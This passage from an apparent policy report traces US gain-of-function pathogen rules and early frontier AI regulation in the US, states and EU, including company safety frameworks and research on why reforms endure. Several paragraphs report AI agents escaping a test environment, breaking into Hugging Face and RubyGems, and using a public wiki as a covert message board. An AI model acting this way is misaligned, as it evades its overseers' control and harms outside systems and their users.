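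The pandemic also showed that rules can leave a gap if they are hard to relax, because officials may decide not to apply them at all. The select agent rules are backed by a statute, which let the department waive their requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days, far too short for the pandemic. Officials told GAO that listing SARS-CoV-2 would burden the hospitals and laboratories that were testing and treating patients. CDC listed only laboratory-made hybrids of the virus.

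### The 2022 statute and the 2024 policy

In December 2022, before the board had finished, Congress put part of the process into law. Section 2315 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 requires the White House science office, OSTP, to review federal policy on research with enhanced pathogens at least every four years. Congress left the content of the policy to OSTP, so a president can use the required review to tighten or loosen the rules.

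On 6 May 2024, OSTP released a policy that combined oversight of enhanced pathogens with oversight of dual-use research. NIH listed four earlier documents that the policy would supersede, including the P3CO framework. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, explains that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a version OSTP had proposed the year before.

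Universities would have a year to prepare. COGR, which represents research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. Critics of gain-of-function research were happier. Marc Lipsitch, who had pushed for tighter rules since the H5N1 experiments, gave the policy an A minus for being clearer and more specific than the old guidance. But Zimmer and Mueller reported that he was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

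An opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the policy the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of science and asked Congress to extend the rules to all such research, whoever funded it. The NSABB had made much the same request in 2016.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to revise or replace it.

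### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

The order also directed agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready. OSTP had 120 days to write it but took more than 14 months. GAO's 2026 report still listed the older policies of 2012 to 2017 among the rules in place, which suggests how confusing this period was.

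The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time that Lipsitch supported the order cautiously, while other experts thought its vague, broad wording could stop useful, low-risk studies. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, gave the details. NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign institutions in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend other dangerous gain-of-function research, including unfunded collaborations, according to the University of Maine. Grantees had until 30 June to report any work that NIH had missed, a period of 13 days according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

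The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds most of NIH's pathogen research, had identified projects that might fall under the definition, then shortened the list to those it judged really did. NIH called this assessment inappropriate in a public statement reproduced by OncoDaily. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the institute to submit every project for a temporary pause.

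GAO had worried that officials had too much discretion under the P3CO framework and were referring too few projects for review. Memoli removed that discretion, but the suspensions that followed seemed too broad. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. Scientists do not usually regard tuberculosis as a likely source of a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects did not use pathogens directly, but studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses.

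NIH probably suspended the tuberculosis projects because the order's definition covers resistance to treatment as well as transmissibility, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis. Pausing every project on an unfiltered list is defensible if someone sorts through the list within a few weeks, but NIH has kept these projects suspended for more than a year and has since added at least a few more.

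### What the July 2026 policy bans

OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the government released it eight days later. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

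1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting useful immunity, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other measures used against it, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

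The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They might threaten living things in general, although some scientists think it is too early for a ban. The last outcome would rule out recreating the 1918 influenza virus, according to 虎嗅网. Ten years earlier, Gryphon Scientific had used that virus as its baseline for judging other experiments.

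An experiment on this list is forbidden only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and heavy losses to farming. A footnote adds that some research will help to develop medical products, and that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. The ban's reach therefore depends on the official applying it, who could extend it to a great deal of ordinary microbiology or use the footnote to excuse an experiment that the drafters wanted to stop.

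Take the virologist who wanted to make a bird flu virus more transmissible. Under the 2017 framework, the proposal could win funding if reviewers thought the benefits justified the risks. Now it would almost certainly be ineligible from the start. A researcher whose work might lead to a listed outcome, but is not meant to, faces a longer process:

1. The researcher declares in writing that the proposal is potential dangerous gain-of-function research.
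2. A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps to prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
4. A single review body for the whole government examines these and should give its recommendation within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

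The review body addresses several old complaints. Its members come from fields including biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and medicine, and must have no conflicts of interest. It must publish their names and report annually on its recommendations. Funding agencies set up the body and still make the final decision, so Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, was only partly right when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that they would no longer assess their own work. The policy does not explicitly require the agencies to follow the body's advice.

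The U.S. government also tried to fix the vagueness that GAO had found in the framework. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a listed outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely do not count. This is better than no standard, but experts could easily disagree about whether a 1 percent chance is trivial.

Institutions and researchers who break the rules may lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Even people who did not intend to break the rules can be penalised, because the penalties also cover failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results. Anyone who gets such a result must stop work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

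Privately funded research gets closer attention than before, but only at institutions that also take federal funds for life sciences. These institutions must check all their research against the definitions and, each year, report any that may qualify to their main funding agency. The ban itself applies only to federal money. The policy's drafters conceded that they needed a new statute to cover everything else, and an interagency group will explore what to propose.

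### Deadlines

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance for institutions. Counted from the date on the document, these periods ended on 18 October and 17 November 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for scientific societies, counts from the release on 28 July, so its deadlines are 26 October and 25 November. The policy's opening section also gives a different period for the guidance, 180 days.

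Both of the earlier deadlines had passed by 5 December 2026, whichever way they are counted, and it is unclear whether the agencies met them. In early September, NIH still listed all the flagged research as paused. The policy requires an announcement of the review body's members, but none seems to have followed. By 16 January 2027, institutions must have their committees in place and name an official responsible for compliance, and agencies should have written the new terms into their grants and contracts.

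A missed deadline leaves the suspension in force. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once the guidance and review mechanisms exist, after which NIH can process the flagged projects. Late reviews of the select agent list also left existing restrictions in force. Under the suspension, however, a tuberculosis project that may not meet the definition has to wait as long as one that does.

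### Reactions to the ban

OSTP argues that the new policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard", makes everyone involved accountable and will restore public trust. The U.S. government also insists that it does not mean to obstruct basic research or the development of essential medical products.

Even supporters of tighter rules doubt that the standard is clear. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as expecting that the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His doubt is significant because he has wanted stronger controls for more than a decade, had praised the 2024 policy, and lacks the obvious reason to dislike a ban that researchers who do the experiments have.

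Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, calling the policy "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. Gronvall argued that scientists often do experiments because they can't predict the results. That makes the penalty for failing to recognise an unexpected result especially worrying. She also said that earlier administrations had tried to keep controls on pathogens from getting in the way of work on treatments, whereas this one was betting that no serious outbreak would happen during its term. The suspended antibody projects are good evidence of the effect Gronvall describes but much weaker evidence that it was intended, since nervous officials applying a badly drafted definition would produce the same suspensions.

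The American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the banned categories, but its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards making the rest of the world meet American safety standards. He worried that broad reporting duties and severe penalties would make scientists fear the consequences of doing research more than they valued its benefits to public health. Other specialists told Infection Control Today (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026) that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

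How much the country would lose is uncertain. GAO reviewed the literature for its 2026 report and found broad agreement that this research can be dangerous and that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. It found no such agreement on whether the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. But seven of the eleven publications GAO used were commentaries and only two were research articles, so it was mostly surveying opinion.

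### Why the rules swung towards prohibition

The ban is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that oversight erodes. A broader policy, and then a prohibition, replaced a review that few people noticed and NIH seldom used. Downs allowed for occasional revivals of interest after a problem has left the centre of attention, and COVID-19 caused one. But his cycle does not explain why the strictest rules arrived in 2025 and 2026, years after the worst of the pandemic.

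Persistent politicians are a better explanation for the timing. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky had repeatedly introduced bills to establish an independent review board, and when President Trump returned to office, critics of the research gained allies in the White House. A committed minority can evidently tighten rules, just as determined opponents brought down the Office of Economic Opportunity.

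New evidence explains the earlier steps better than the later ones. The board recommended a wider definition because COVID-19 had shown that a virus with a low fatality rate could still be catastrophic. Between 2024 and 2026, nobody published a comparable finding about the danger of the experiments themselves, and the origin of the pandemic was no closer to being settled. The choice of projects also suggests that officials were not following the evidence on pandemic risk, since half of those on the list involved tuberculosis.

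All of these rules came from the executive branch, which could replace each of them without asking Congress:

| Rule | Issued | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause | October 2014, under Obama | The health department's framework ended it in December 2017, under Trump |
| P3CO framework | December 2017, under Trump | Stayed in place under Biden until OSTP wrote a successor |
| Policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | May 2024, under Biden | Trump ordered its replacement the day before it was due to take effect |
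| Suspension under Executive Order 14292 | May 2025, under Trump | Continues until the guidance and review body exist |
| Funding ban | July 2026, under Trump | Due for review by July 2030 |

The government has both tightened and loosened its executive rules in this field, and it has changed them more often when politicians were paying attention than when they were not. The P3CO framework survived the handover from Trump to Biden and went more than six years without a replacement, probably because it restricted so few people that hardly anyone had a reason to attack it. Once political attention returned, the government changed course three times in little more than two years.

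Wolinetz (2024) defended flexible oversight in testimony to the Senate, arguing that policy seldom moves as fast as science. This is a good argument for letting officials adjust rules when they learn something, as NIH did with *E. coli* K-12, but a poor defence of the White House's decision in May 2025. The White House suddenly dropped a policy that universities had spent a year preparing for, without new scientific findings to justify the change. Compliance staff who went through this may reasonably put less effort into preparing for the next policy.

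A statute could make the rules more stable. In March 2025 members of both houses introduced bills to create an independent board that would have to approve federal funding for high-risk research, but the July 2026 policy still had to rely on grant conditions. The existing statute requires OSTP to review its policy without favouring either a ban or a return to case-by-case approval. If the current administration doesn't carry out the next review, the president who takes office in January 2029 will have to.

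## 2023 to 2026: how early frontier AI rules have fared

The White House also wrote the first binding federal rules on frontier AI, and they lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden issued them on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training run, the security around the finished model and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, a sign of how much officials worried about AI helping someone design a pathogen.

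The alarm that led to the order came from the sudden success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and from public letters in 2023 in which leading researchers and company heads warned of catastrophe. No AI accident had prompted the order. The recombinant DNA rules had also begun with scientists' warnings.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform six months earlier, and tech groups had threatened to challenge the order, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and says that removing them unleashed innovation. This argument is about the burden of regulation and doesn't rest on any finding that frontier models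 were safer than Biden's advisers had thought.

The public also remained worried about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and was still 50 percent in 2025. The change of government explains the timing of the revocation, and industry's dislike of the order probably helps explain why the platform included repeal.

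Some of what Biden set up survived. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Downs would have expected an office to outlast the policy that created it. But AI developers no longer had to report to the government, and the department never finished the rule that would have made those reports routine.

### The order that shrank in twelve days

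In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that it alarmed intelligence officials and the cybersecurity industry. NOTUS reports that the administration's tone on safety changed soon after. Officials drafted an order inviting companies to give the government early access to their most capable models, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May.

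Trump cancelled the event hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June he signed a milder version of the order in private. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of access before release was cut from 90 days in the earlier draft to a month, and that industry had complained of overregulation.

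Participation is voluntary, and the order is not to be read as creating a licence or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Officials contrasted this with what they called Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

Whether the June order was a rollback depends on what it is compared with. It was weaker than the May draft and much weaker than the 2023 order, which companies could not decline. But officials gained something, because there had been no general federal scheme of this kind for the previous sixteen months. The new order is also better aimed in one respect, since it covers models that reach a threshold of skill at cyberattack, while the 2023 order used the number of computing operations as a rough measure of danger.

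New evidence about what a model could do led to this order, and industry pressure and rivalry with China weakened it. Both happened within weeks, while officials and the press were paying close attention.

### Accidents, then an accord

That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists two more cases that became public in September: OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and in May they had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages.

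The federal response was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the audits are to be independent, the companies promised protections against models unintentionally getting into systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. The accord's name comes from an instruction to federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

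Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Biden had obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including outside testing before release. Three years later, after accidents had occurred, the federal government was again relying on voluntary promises. The accord goes further on board oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it becomes binding, a company can leave it as easily as a laboratory could have left the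 1974 moratorium.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. That is a wider group than the one that shaped the June order, though consultation is not binding.

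### California, New York and the fight over pre-emption

With no federal statute, the binding American rules on frontier AI are state laws. California's legislature first passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo a yearly outside audit, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

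Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and in September 2025 signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require audits or ban releases.

Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground.

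New York also ended up with a weaker law than its legislature first passed. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations and its own ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and aligned most of the text with California's law. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

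Neither state had an AI accident to respond to. In both, the legislature wrote the stricter text and the governor softened it amid heavy lobbying by companies. The stricter provisions never came into force, so this was not a rollback in the usual sense, but organised interests can evidently weaken a rule before it becomes law as well as after.

Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which the White House fact sheet presents as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and told agencies to look for grounds to pre-empt state laws or withhold funds.

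An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends largely on the courts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every such federal move since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal AI bill. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes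 into statute.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But its twice-yearly audits would have been stricter than anything in California's law. The draft would have replaced state disclosure rules with federal inspection for frontier developers, so it was not simply a rollback. Pre-emption had caused similar trouble for the House's recombinant DNA bill in 1978.

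By late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* notes, and the federal government was fighting Colorado in court over its AI statute. Democrats then did well in the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

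### Europe postpones one half of its law and enforces the other

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the early laws, and no accident prompted it either. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as a law about risky uses of AI. During negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

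In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the largest group of the Act's duties was due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Apply from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Same dates |
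| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must ensure it | Employers must take measures to support it |
| Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

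The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies and national governments were not ready. In 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement, according to 高.

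That is a respectable reason, since a company can hardly comply with a requirement that nobody has specified. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also recalls talk of "burden reduction" and of protecting Europe's competitiveness, and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and objects that the Omnibus left that unchanged. Someone who wanted the original rules would object to the same postponement because it delays them.

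The delay will also have lasting effects, because a company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Each extra month allows companies to exempt more systems this way. Delay had helped preserve controls in the select agent reviews, but here it favoured companies because the rules had not yet taken effect.

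None of this changed the duties on frontier models. On 2 August 2026, on schedule, the Commission gained the power to demand documents and access, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattack and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Omnibus also extended the authority of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to more systems built on such models.

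The staff is small for the job, with 36 people in the evaluation unit according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, and urged the office to be more active.

The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer for such providers, describes a clear change from the previous year's cooperative supervision. More than 30 providers received requests, but most of them were not already talking to the office informally. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

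Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and says American blocks on two Anthropic models in June had already shown how fast a model can become unavailable in Europe. OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Graz wiki, but Regnier declined to say when it arrived. The timing matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before they publicly confirmed it.

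Within one summer, the EU postponed its rules for hiring software and began enforcing its rules for frontier models. Fading attention explains neither change, because the postponement was a response to missing standards and worries about competitiveness, and enforcement began on a date that legislators had written into the Act two years earlier. That date happened to fall just after an accident.

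### What companies took out of their own frameworks

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in pathogen research, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks.

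A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, and both of these have changed a good deal.

| | Dropped or loosened | Added | Reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Persuasion as a tracked risk; the "low" and "medium" risk levels; fixed safeguards regardless of what rivals do | Published reports on safeguards; research on newer risks, such as models hiding their abilities | Concentrate on severe, measurable harms; other policies cover persuasion; a rival may change the level of risk |
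| Anthropic, September 2023 to February 2026 | The promise to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready; protection of some models against sophisticated insiders | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and outside review of some reports | Pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers; tests gave unclear answers; governments had not acted |

OpenAI's most debated addition was a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

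OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, which looks like a judgement about evidence. Google DeepMind, with access to much the same research, judged differently and added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy was the bigger retreat. The first version committed the company to stop training a model if its precautions were inadequate for the model's dangers. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding precautions into the second group. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also conceded that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

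The first argument, about competition, is serious, although any company in a race could use it to justify almost any loosening. The second, about uncertainty, can also justify strict rules. Uncertainty was NIH's reason for starting strict in 1976, whereas Anthropic was treating it partly as a reason to stop relying on its thresholds.

California's law had been in force for less than two months at that point. It lets a large developer materially change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that drops a promise therefore has to do so in public. The health department never required that much disclosure of itself for P3CO reviews.

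Meanwhile, outside scrutiny has increased. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

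These evaluators see far more than an outsider reading a safety report, but the companies chose them, set the terms and can decline to renew the agreements. The agreements were made during a year of accidents and rising political pressure, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do in a quieter year.

### Premature rules or lost protection

The best argument that the early rules were badly targeted is that they measured the wrong thing. The threshold of 10^26 operations was a guess made in 2023 about which models might be dangerous. Since then, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which a count of training operations mostly misses. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. In Europe, legislators designed the high-risk rules before chatbots were common, focusing on uses such as hiring, and set dates that the standards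 bodies could not meet. Enforcing those rules on time might have made companies spend heavily on legal advice without making anyone safer.

The 1976 recombinant DNA rules are weaker support for this case than they seem. Nobody had produced anything like the K-12 risk studies for frontier AI before January 2025, and later developments, from Mythos to Hugging Face, pointed towards more risk.

It is fair to criticize bans and expensive precautions as premature, because they impose burdens for a danger that may not exist. That criticism is weak against a duty to report, which costs a large company little and is most useful when nobody yet knows how big the danger is. The 2023 order was mostly a duty to report, so by revoking it the government gave up information more than control, much as NIH did when it stopped keeping records of recombinant DNA experiments.

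It is uncertain how much that information would have helped. If the duty had still applied in spring 2026, Anthropic would have had to share its test results for Mythos if the model was over the threshold, and security officials might have been less surprised. The order would not have let officials delay the release. It also covered training and testing but did not require companies to report accidents, so it might have done nothing about the agents that attacked RubyGems in May. The public learned of that attack from outside researchers four months later.

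## What makes safety rules last, and what frontier AI rules would need

A new president ended the federal duty to report on frontier models with one signature on his first day in office. Sturdier measures also fail, though usually more slowly. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms after their enactment: in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, the welfare state and government procurement. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a column about the book, points out that politicians made these changes for the general public, without support from powerful interest groups and often with opposition from some. Most safety rules start out in the same position.

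Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the established group of specialists and lobbyists around a policy. Airline deregulation did this when Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares, and airlines then built route networks that made sense only without it. Pathogen oversight never had such a break. NIH and the scientists it funded dominated the field both before and after the 1976 Guidelines.

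In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said a policy becomes harder to remove by creating a coalition that benefits from it, leading people or firms to make investments they can't easily reverse, and weakening or dividing its opponents. A policy is in danger if it imposes large, early losses on a few groups and spreads its benefits thinly. Patashnik's example of a benefit that is hard to rally people around was public health regulation that slightly reduces the spread of disease, even if it is very valuable to society. Rallying people around laboratory safety rules is even harder, because nobody can identify the outbreaks they prevented.

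A law's survival can also make it easy to miss how much the law has been weakened. Patashnik noted that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, survived ten years of attacks but lost several of the parts its economists had counted on to control costs, including a tax on expensive health plans.

### How often laws, programmes and orders die

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal domestic programmes enacted between 1971 and 2003. By Patashnik's account, they found that in each of its first ten years a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of dying or changing into something else, and about a 1 percent chance of outright termination. The risk is much lower after the first decade. Around 15 percent of programmes die within 20 years.

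Elections make a large difference to whether a programme survives. According to Good Authority's *The policy consequences of the 2010 election*, the same researchers found that a programme's chance of being ended doubles when the party that enacted it loses 10 percent of its seats in Congress. If that party gains 10 percent, the chance falls by 80 percent.

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that over a 60-year period, bills to repeal laws were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals. Repeals are most likely in the ten years after a law passes, and they succeed mainly when a united party takes power after a long time in opposition. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers repeals from 1877 to 2012, adds that tax laws and wartime laws are the most likely to be repealed. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals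 laws because they work badly. This is one point in favour of leaving adjustments to an agency, since NIH at least looked at studies of *E. coli* K-12 before it relaxed the rules for it.

Executive orders last longer than their reputation suggests. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the orders issued since 1937, and many of those revocations were routine cleanup. A single Reagan order in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, most of them obsolete. Thrower (2017) argued in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* that an order is more likely to be revoked if the president's party also controlled Congress at the signing, because the president had less need to compromise. Biden's AI order is an exception, since Republicans held the House when he signed it in October 2023 and Trump still revoked it. Its revocation is consistent with the more general finding that orders are most likely to be revoked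 when the presidency changes party.

Orders that move or release government assets last longer, partly because revoking them achieves less. A president can cancel a declassification policy but can't make published documents secret again. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that an order can also strengthen a weak interest group, which then helps to defend the policy. The 2023 AI order had little time to produce effects that revoking it wouldn't undo, or to strengthen a group that would defend it.

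### A finding that points the other way

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *How long do policy changes matter*, summarises research on more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. All the votes were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so the outcomes were largely a matter of chance. Comparing the policies that passed with those that failed therefore shows how passing a policy affects whether it is in force later. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed.

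The explanation that best fitted the data was that people lost interest in the policy after the vote, so the result stood. On this evidence, fading attention helps a rule last. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which counts against Patashnik's view. Policies that affected more people directly, or had more news coverage beforehand, were less likely to last.

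The two accounts are easier to reconcile because they measure different things. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in force, so a weakened rule could still count. Policies also persisted less when politicians could adjust them up or down, as they can with a tax. Safety rules contain many requirements that can be adjusted this way. NIH relaxed many of those in its recombinant DNA rules, but the rules would still count as surviving by Freitas-Groff's measure.

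### What happened to financial rules

Like safety rules, financial rules usually come out of a crisis, and an organised industry then has to live with them. John Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, calls the rise and retreat of financial rules the Regulatory Sine Curve. After a crash, angry voters and legislators overcome the industry's resistance to strict laws. Then the public loses interest, and the industry lobbies to unwind the laws piece by piece.

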